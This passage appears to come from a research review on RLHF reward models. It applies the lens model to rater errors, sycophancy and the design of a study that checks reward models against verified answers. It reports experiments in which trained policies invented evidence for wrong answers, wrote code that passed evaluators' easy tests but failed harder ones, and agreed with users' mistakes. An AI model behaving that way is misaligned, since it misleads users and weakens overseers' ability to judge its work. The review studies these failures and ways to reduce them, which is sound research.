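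Reinforcement learning works similarly, scaling each answer's probability by an exponential function of its score. In both cases, an error can't grow much if the policy almost never makes it. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest that a policy confident in its knowledge would be fairly safe from this effect.

They also tested the theory on prompts in which users suggested wrong answers. Choosing from more candidates increased the share of sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward model had, on average, scored agreeing with the user higher than correcting them, and reduced it on the other prompts.

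Optimization doesn't always make a policy more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-n selection, the answers became less likely to repeat a user's mistaken attribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give warmer feedback on arguments the user liked. The two methods started from different models, so the difference could come from either the method or the starting model.

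Developers can't detect these problems by watching the reward model's scores. Wu had reward models choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and checked their choices with a separate reward model trained on the original labels. When half of the training labels were swapped at random, selection brought no improvement. The selected answers' scores still rose as the number of answers grew, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

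### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. In two experiments, a policy answered questions about long stories by picking one of two options and arguing for it. One experiment trained the policy with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and the other with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which option was correct, with the story in front of them.

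The third experiment was about programming, and evaluators had ten minutes per program. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually tried only a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest ones. This handwritten model of the raters was fairly good. Its judgments had a correlation of .59 with people's, compared with .63 between people.

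| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | People's error rate before and after training | Change in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for one of them. The policies had learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers and write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones.

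An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two options. In the simple model above, raters can do worse than chance only if their shared rule is wrong more than half the time. If these raters followed the rule on 80% of the questions, the rule would be right on about 36% of all the questions, compared with 41.5% for the raters. A perfectly consistent copy of the raters would have been less accurate than they were.

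Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the story experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models were never given the stories. The policy was given only the beginning of each, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough to determine the answer. Re was therefore low for both models. The reward model could reward only how convincing an argument sounded, and the policy could learn little else. In their full account on ICLR Blogposts, they report that training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when they repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer policy and complete stories.

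Their check shows that the original experiments are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. They didn't repeat the human study, so the check doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. In the programming experiment, which they examined less closely, about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy to see in full, a smaller fault than in the story experiments.

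*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern on other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the evaluator's top rating, 48% more than before. On political questions, empty rhetoric rose by about 6%, and unverified claims and true but misleading statements each rose by about 4%.

### Correcting errors where they arise

When the raters' rule gives too much weight to a visible cue, developers can add training pairs that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that raters had rejected, rewrote them to be longer, vaguer or fuller of jargon, and labeled them as worse than the answers the raters had preferred. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and their accuracy on RewardBench was practically unchanged. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly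 for lists and flattery, which the models hadn't been overvaluing, so developers need to measure whether a model overvalues a cue before they correct for it.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. For example, if every agreeing answer scored exactly 1 point above every correction, the penalty would be 1 point. They haven't tested this version, though they cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

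Better data collection may prevent part of the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters and a better balance between prompts where the user is right and prompts where the user is wrong. The low figures for Community Alignment make this plausible, but the researchers didn't train a reward model on rebalanced data.

Replacing people with AI judges could make sycophancy worse. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model on the scores of an AI judge told to emphasize these values. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play them down.

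Asking raters for more careful judgments helps only if they have the knowledge to make them. When Wu and Aji asked for separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became better at penalizing factual errors, but crowd workers didn't. Written explanations are a poor safeguard too. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people chose between pairs of answers and then had to justify their choices. On some trials, Wu secretly swapped the answer they had chosen for the one they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps and often praised the rejected answer.

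Another approach is to train the reward model to give less weight to judgments the raters couldn't make reliably. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well each label is likely to reflect the rater's true preference. A label on a technical claim that the rater couldn't check, for example, would have little influence. In a test with unreliable raters, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than standard ones did. But someone has to specify what the raters can judge, because no one can infer it from the labels alone.

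If the missing facts exist in a document, developers can give the document to the reward model and the policy. Chandna and colleagues reran their improved story experiment with the stories cut short again, and the policy did little better than guessing. Most of the rise to 72% therefore came from the complete stories rather than the newer model.

Checking labels against facts addresses the error most directly. To estimate how much such labels could help, Sharma and colleagues instructed a policy to agree with the user and had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones. That remaining 25% must be cases where none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. Sharma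 and colleagues also added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. This took almost no extra effort and reduced sycophancy somewhat, which suggests that the reward model had some information about the facts that its ordinary scores didn't reflect.

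## Lens-model measurements of language models, and a test for reward models

In 2026 several researchers applied the lens model, or ideas taken from it, to language models.

### Weights inferred from decisions

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested whether language models weigh evidence the way an organization does. They used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, and had GPT-5.4-mini code each case on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delays and access to a lawyer. Ten models then decided the same cases. Weller and Barkett fitted one regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's, then compared each model's weights with the court's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

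The similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to .84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models with weights more like the court's also reached the court's verdict more often (a correlation of .85), as expected, because similar weights usually produce similar verdicts. When the prompt described the court's weights, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose by .91.

Cosine similarity resembles G but ignores how the cues correlate. In the earlier example of two cues with a correlation of .5, weights of 3 to 1 have a G of .96 with equal weights, but a cosine of .89. The court's decisions are also judgments, so the comparison measures whether a model judges like the court, not whether either is right.

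In a second test, five models judged credit applicants from a historical German dataset. They agreed with the bank's recorded decisions in only 44% to 54% of cases, while a regression on the same cues agreed in 71.5%. Given one applicant that a model had approved and one it had rejected, a regression predicting the model's decisions from the same cues could tell which was which at least 90% of the time. The models were applying their rules consistently, but the rules matched the bank's poorly, so removing their inconsistency would have barely increased their agreement with the bank.

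The models' self-reported weights were unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, but that cue accounted for .15 of the model's fitted weights at first and .03 after the prompt described the bank's rule. Asking raters what they look for is therefore a poor substitute for fitting a model to their choices.

### Recognizing a cue without using it

Regression weights can mislead when cues overlap. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, avoided this by changing one cue at a time. In each of their scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact. One has been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which source's claim it supported. They then exchanged the two records and measured how far the model's choices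 moved:

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of exchanging the records | Effect of independent evidence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point | 0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points | 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points | 14 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points | 8 points |

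All five models could identify the better record, but that record's influence on their choices ranged from none to total. The third effect compares reports from separate observations with reports that repeat a single observation. The last column should be near zero, because the order of two reports in a text is not evidence of which is true.

These influences also depended on the prompt. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the sources' records on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26, and organizing those facts and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The scenarios have no correct answer while the sources disagree, so the experiment can measure how a model uses cues but not G. When a trusted record settled the question, every model in the table was at least 96% accurate.

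### What a model represents and what it answers

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) came closest to a full lens-model analysis. It splits the judge's side of the lens into two lenses, one from the cues in a text to the model's internal representation and the other from that representation to the answer. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states and the correct answers, measure how much usable information passes through the first lens.

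One task was to tell 800 genuine hotel reviews from 800 fakes. Given one of each, probes picked the genuine review 96% to 98% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50% to 73% of the time. Fifteen cues predicted which reviews were genuine with an Re of .56, while the G of the models' answers ranged from .15 to .83. After post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, the models judged long, detailed reviews to be genuine, although length had almost no validity (.03). They made no use of the most valid cue, first-person pronouns, which were more common in the fakes.

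Another task was to tell whether short German chat messages came from students or from AI systems. Four post-trained models had a G between −.49 and −.61, meaning that they tended to weight the cues in the opposite direction to their actual validity. Long words and a formal style made the models more likely to label a message as AI-written, but the AI-written messages, which imitated a private group chat, had fewer long words than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing.

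The rule fitted to Gemma 3 12B's answers had a G of −.58, and the cues had an Re of .40 on new messages. A copy that applied this rule with perfect consistency would therefore have a validity of about −.23, which is lower than the validity of the answers themselves unless C was also negative.

Correct labels don't guarantee a positive G on other kinds of text. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labeled judgments of news articles to another model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but it ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, because features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats.

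### Human raters and a known outcome

All three studies examined language models that answered questions from a prompt. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides comparable evidence on human raters. Participants in a forecasting tournament rated how useful other people's written reasoning was, without seeing the forecasts. The researchers used GPT-4o to score the texts on features such as appeals to facts and extreme confidence, and checked the forecasts against what later happened.

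Across 5,190 texts, the average rating correlated only .07 with the accuracy of the forecasts. A formula based on GPT-4o's scores and fitted to earlier seasons correlated .23 with accuracy. Noise in the ratings explains little of this difference. Each text had about 11 ratings, and two raters' scores correlated .33, so by the pooling formula, unlimited ratings would have raised the validity only from .07 to about .08. The raters' main problem was how they weighted the texts' features. The square root of a text's word count correlated .62 with the ratings but −.03 with accuracy, while extreme confidence, the strongest sign of a bad forecast, hardly affected the ratings.

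The same figures give a rough estimate of G. The average ratings correlated .17 with the accuracy formula and .74 with the best prediction of the ratings themselves. Dividing the first by the second gives a G of about .23. A model of these raters would therefore have a validity of .23 × .23, or .05, slightly below the raters' own .07.

Raters did better in a second study of 42,809 texts, where people rated how helpful each text was for updating their own forecasts. Their ratings correlated .19 with accuracy, compared with .16 for the formula, which the researchers hadn't refitted to the new data.

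As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the lens model equation to both a trained reward model and the raters who supplied its labels. Three studies come close. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly the same features affected people and reward models, but had no criterion apart from people's preferences. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) compares three existing reward models with repeated human ratings of 1,600 summaries, but the models weren't trained on those ratings. Karvetski and colleagues had raters and a criterion, but no reward model.

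### A study that would answer the question

The study needs answers whose quality can be checked without the raters. Programming answers would work if thorough hidden tests determine which are correct, and so would answers about a document if specialists have verified every claim. Each pair would contain one correct and one incorrect answer, in random order. The pairs should be typical of what a policy writes, because the raters would look worse than they are on a set full of misleading answers and better than they are on a set with none.

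One pool of raters would label, say, 10,000 pairs for training and another 2,000 pairs that the reward model never sees. One label per training pair is enough, but each held-out pair needs about nine raters so that researchers can tell which pairs most raters get wrong. Raters would also judge some held-out pairs again a few weeks later, without seeing their first choices. If they agree with themselves about 80% of the time, researchers could estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points from 1,000 repeated judgments.

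AI raters need a different retest, because at a temperature of 0 they may just give the same ratings again. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) make trivial changes to the judge's instructions, such as adding typing errors or substituting synonyms. They then fit a statistical model in which each answer has a single underlying quality, but the relationship between quality and ratings can differ for each version of the instructions.

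How well a rater's consistency predicts its accuracy can depend on how consistency is measured. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compares AI raters that estimated people's depression symptoms from conversations. Raters whose scores changed less when the instructions changed tended to be more accurate (a correlation of .71). Internal consistency, meaning how strongly a rater's scores for different symptoms correlated with each other, was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (.02).

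### Estimating the components from choices

To apply the lens model equation to pairs, the researchers would code each choice as +1 for the first answer or −1 for the second, and code the criterion (which answer is correct) the same way. Each cue would be a difference between the two answers, such as how many more words or sources the first one has. The researchers would use the training pairs to fit one regression that predicts the raters' choices from these differences and another that predicts the criterion. They would then calculate G, Rs, Re and C on the held-out pairs.

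Ordinary linear regression fits such data poorly, because a weighted sum can't jump from −1 to +1. Suppose that a rater always picks the longer answer, that the longer answer is always correct, and that differences in length follow a bell curve. The rater is perfectly consistent and always right, but the correlation between length difference and choice is only .80. Rs and Re are therefore both .80 and G is 1, so the fitted rule accounts for only .64 of an achievement of 1. The lens model equation attributes the remaining .36 to unmodeled knowledge, although the rater used only length.

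Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each choice, largely solves this problem. Its remainders may still correlate slightly with the predicted probabilities, which makes the lens model equation an approximation. The researchers should therefore report how much of ra it leaves unexplained. *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* (2016) compares several methods on judgments about patients. The logistic version explained the largest share of the judges' achievement, but it was more vulnerable to overlapping cues when there were few cases. For up to a quarter of the judges, the choice of method changed which cue looked most important. Asking raters how confident they are also helps, though it gives them more work.

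Having a rater judge the same items repeatedly measures consistency without any cues. *RAR^2* (2026) treats each yes-or-no verdict of an AI judge as a random draw, with a probability q of a yes that depends on the answer. The variance of the verdicts is the variance of q across answers plus the average of q × (1 − q). Suppose a rater picks the first answer 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 10% of the time on the other half. The variance of q is .16 and the average of q × (1 − q) is .09, so 64% of the total variance is repeatable. *RAR^2* warns that such estimates are unstable when they rest on only a few answers.

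### How a list of cues can mislead

An incomplete list of cues can make a shared error look like inconsistency. Suppose that raters judge without random error, giving equal weight to accuracy and a confident tone, that the two are uncorrelated, and that only accuracy matters. If the list includes both cues, Rs is 1 and G is .71, so the analysis correctly predicts no gain from removing inconsistency. If the list leaves out tone, G rises to 1 and Rs falls to .71. The raters then appear to know the right rule but apply it inconsistently, and the analysis predicts a large gain. A reward model trained on their labels would not achieve that gain, because it would learn their preference for a confident tone.

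Researchers who list only signs of quality are likely to make this mistake, so the list should also include features that might fool people. They can use the reward model to check the list for gaps. If the reward model predicts raters' choices on new pairs much better than the cues do, the raters are probably using something that isn't on the list.

An AI system that scores the cues can introduce its own errors. If it rates confident answers as more accurate than they are, the "accuracy" cue will partly measure tone, and raters who favor a confident tone will seem to be rewarding accuracy. People should therefore check a sample of the scores.

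The problem with a long list of cues is overfitting. With 34 cues and 300 chat messages, Laubrock found an Re of .56 on the messages used to fit the regression and .40 on new ones. With 15 cues and 1,600 hotel reviews, Re hardly fell (.56 to .55).

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the average rater picks the correct answer on 66% of the 2,000 held-out pairs. Raters who see a pair again repeat their choice 82% of the time, and two raters agree on 70.5% of pairs. Doubling each share and subtracting 1 gives an achievement of .32, a retest reliability of .64 and a correlation between raters of .41.

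The two ceilings follow from the formulas given earlier. Removing one rater's occasion noise could raise validity to .32/√.64, or .40, which corresponds to 70% accuracy. Pooling an unlimited number of raters could raise it to .32/√.41, or .50, which corresponds to 75%.

Suppose the regressions on cues give an Re of .70, a G of .70, an Rs of .60 and a C of .05, where Rs is the correlation between one rater's choices and a rule fitted to everyone's labels. The rule contributes .70 × .70 × .60, or .29, to the average rater's achievement, and unmodeled knowledge contributes .05 × .71 × .80, or .03, for a total of .32. The rule alone would have a validity of .70 × .70, or .49, which is almost as high as the pooled ceiling.

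The variance in one rater's choices can be broken down using the same figures. The shared rule accounts for 36% (Rs squared). Another 5% is shared among the raters but not captured by the cues, 23% is the rater's own stable taste, and 36% is occasion noise.

The researchers then train two reward models on the same labels, one starting from a small pretrained model and the other from a large one:

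| Held-out pairs | One rater | Majority of raters | Small reward model | Large reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right (1,500 pairs) | 82% | 100% | 92% | 93% |
| Majority is wrong (500 pairs) | 18% | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| All pairs | 66% | 75% | 73% | 80% |

The large reward model scores 5 points above the pooled ceiling. With 2,000 pairs, chance could account for only about 3 of those points, so the model must have used knowledge from pretraining or cues that the raters used poorly. The ceiling formula can give too low a value when some pairs are much harder than others, so the test also requires the reward model to beat the majority vote, which it does here.

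The small reward model's 73% is harder to interpret. It is below the pooled ceiling, so noise removal and pooling could have produced the whole gain over a single rater. But the small model disagrees with the majority on 200 pairs. If those disagreements were unrelated to which answer was correct, about 50 would fall on pairs where the majority is wrong, and the model would be right 70% of the time. Instead, 80 do. The small model therefore also benefited from something other than copying its raters, although this can't be seen from its total score alone.

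The number of raters per pair affects this comparison. With nine raters, roughly 20 of the 500 pairs would be in the second row only because several raters happened to make a mistake on the same pair, and that is too few to explain the small model's extra 30. With three, more than a fifth of the pairs in that row would be there by chance.

### Telling the explanations apart

Both reward models were trained on the same labels, so the 7-point difference between them must come from the models they started from. The large one differs from the raters' majority choice more often (on 300 pairs, against 200 for the small one), so its advantage doesn't come from copying the raters more closely. It probably reflects pretrained knowledge or fuller use of the information in the answers.

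*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides a precedent for this control by comparing reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of pretrained models. It finds that each reward model kept some of its base model's value biases. More preference data narrowed the gap between the two groups, but one pair still differed widely after more than 630,000 preferences. Pretraining can therefore add biases as well as knowledge. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a slight preference among reward models for answers written by their own base model. This could distort the test, so the held-out answers should come from unrelated models.

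The researchers could separate pretrained knowledge from fuller reading by asking questions about invented events described in a document that both the raters and the reward model receive. Pretraining can't supply facts about events that never happened, although it still helps a model read. If the large reward model still beats the pooled ceiling, it is probably using the document or the answers more fully than the raters do. The researchers could also move an error from the beginning of an answer to the end. If raters catch it only at the beginning and the reward model catches it in both places, the raters are probably not reading to the end.

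Another control varies the labels and keeps the pretrained model fixed. The researchers could train one copy on one label per pair and another on the majority verdict of nine raters for the same pairs. If label noise was limiting the first copy's accuracy, the second should do better on pairs where the majority is right. It may do worse where the majority is wrong, because majority labels contain the raters' shared errors more consistently.

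A probe could then show how much of the remaining error comes from the labels. The probe, trained on the reward model's internal states and the correct answers, might identify the better answer 90% of the time, while the reward model's own scores identify it only 73% of the time. This would mean that the reward model contains much of the information needed to identify the better answer, but that training on the raters' labels led it to score something else.
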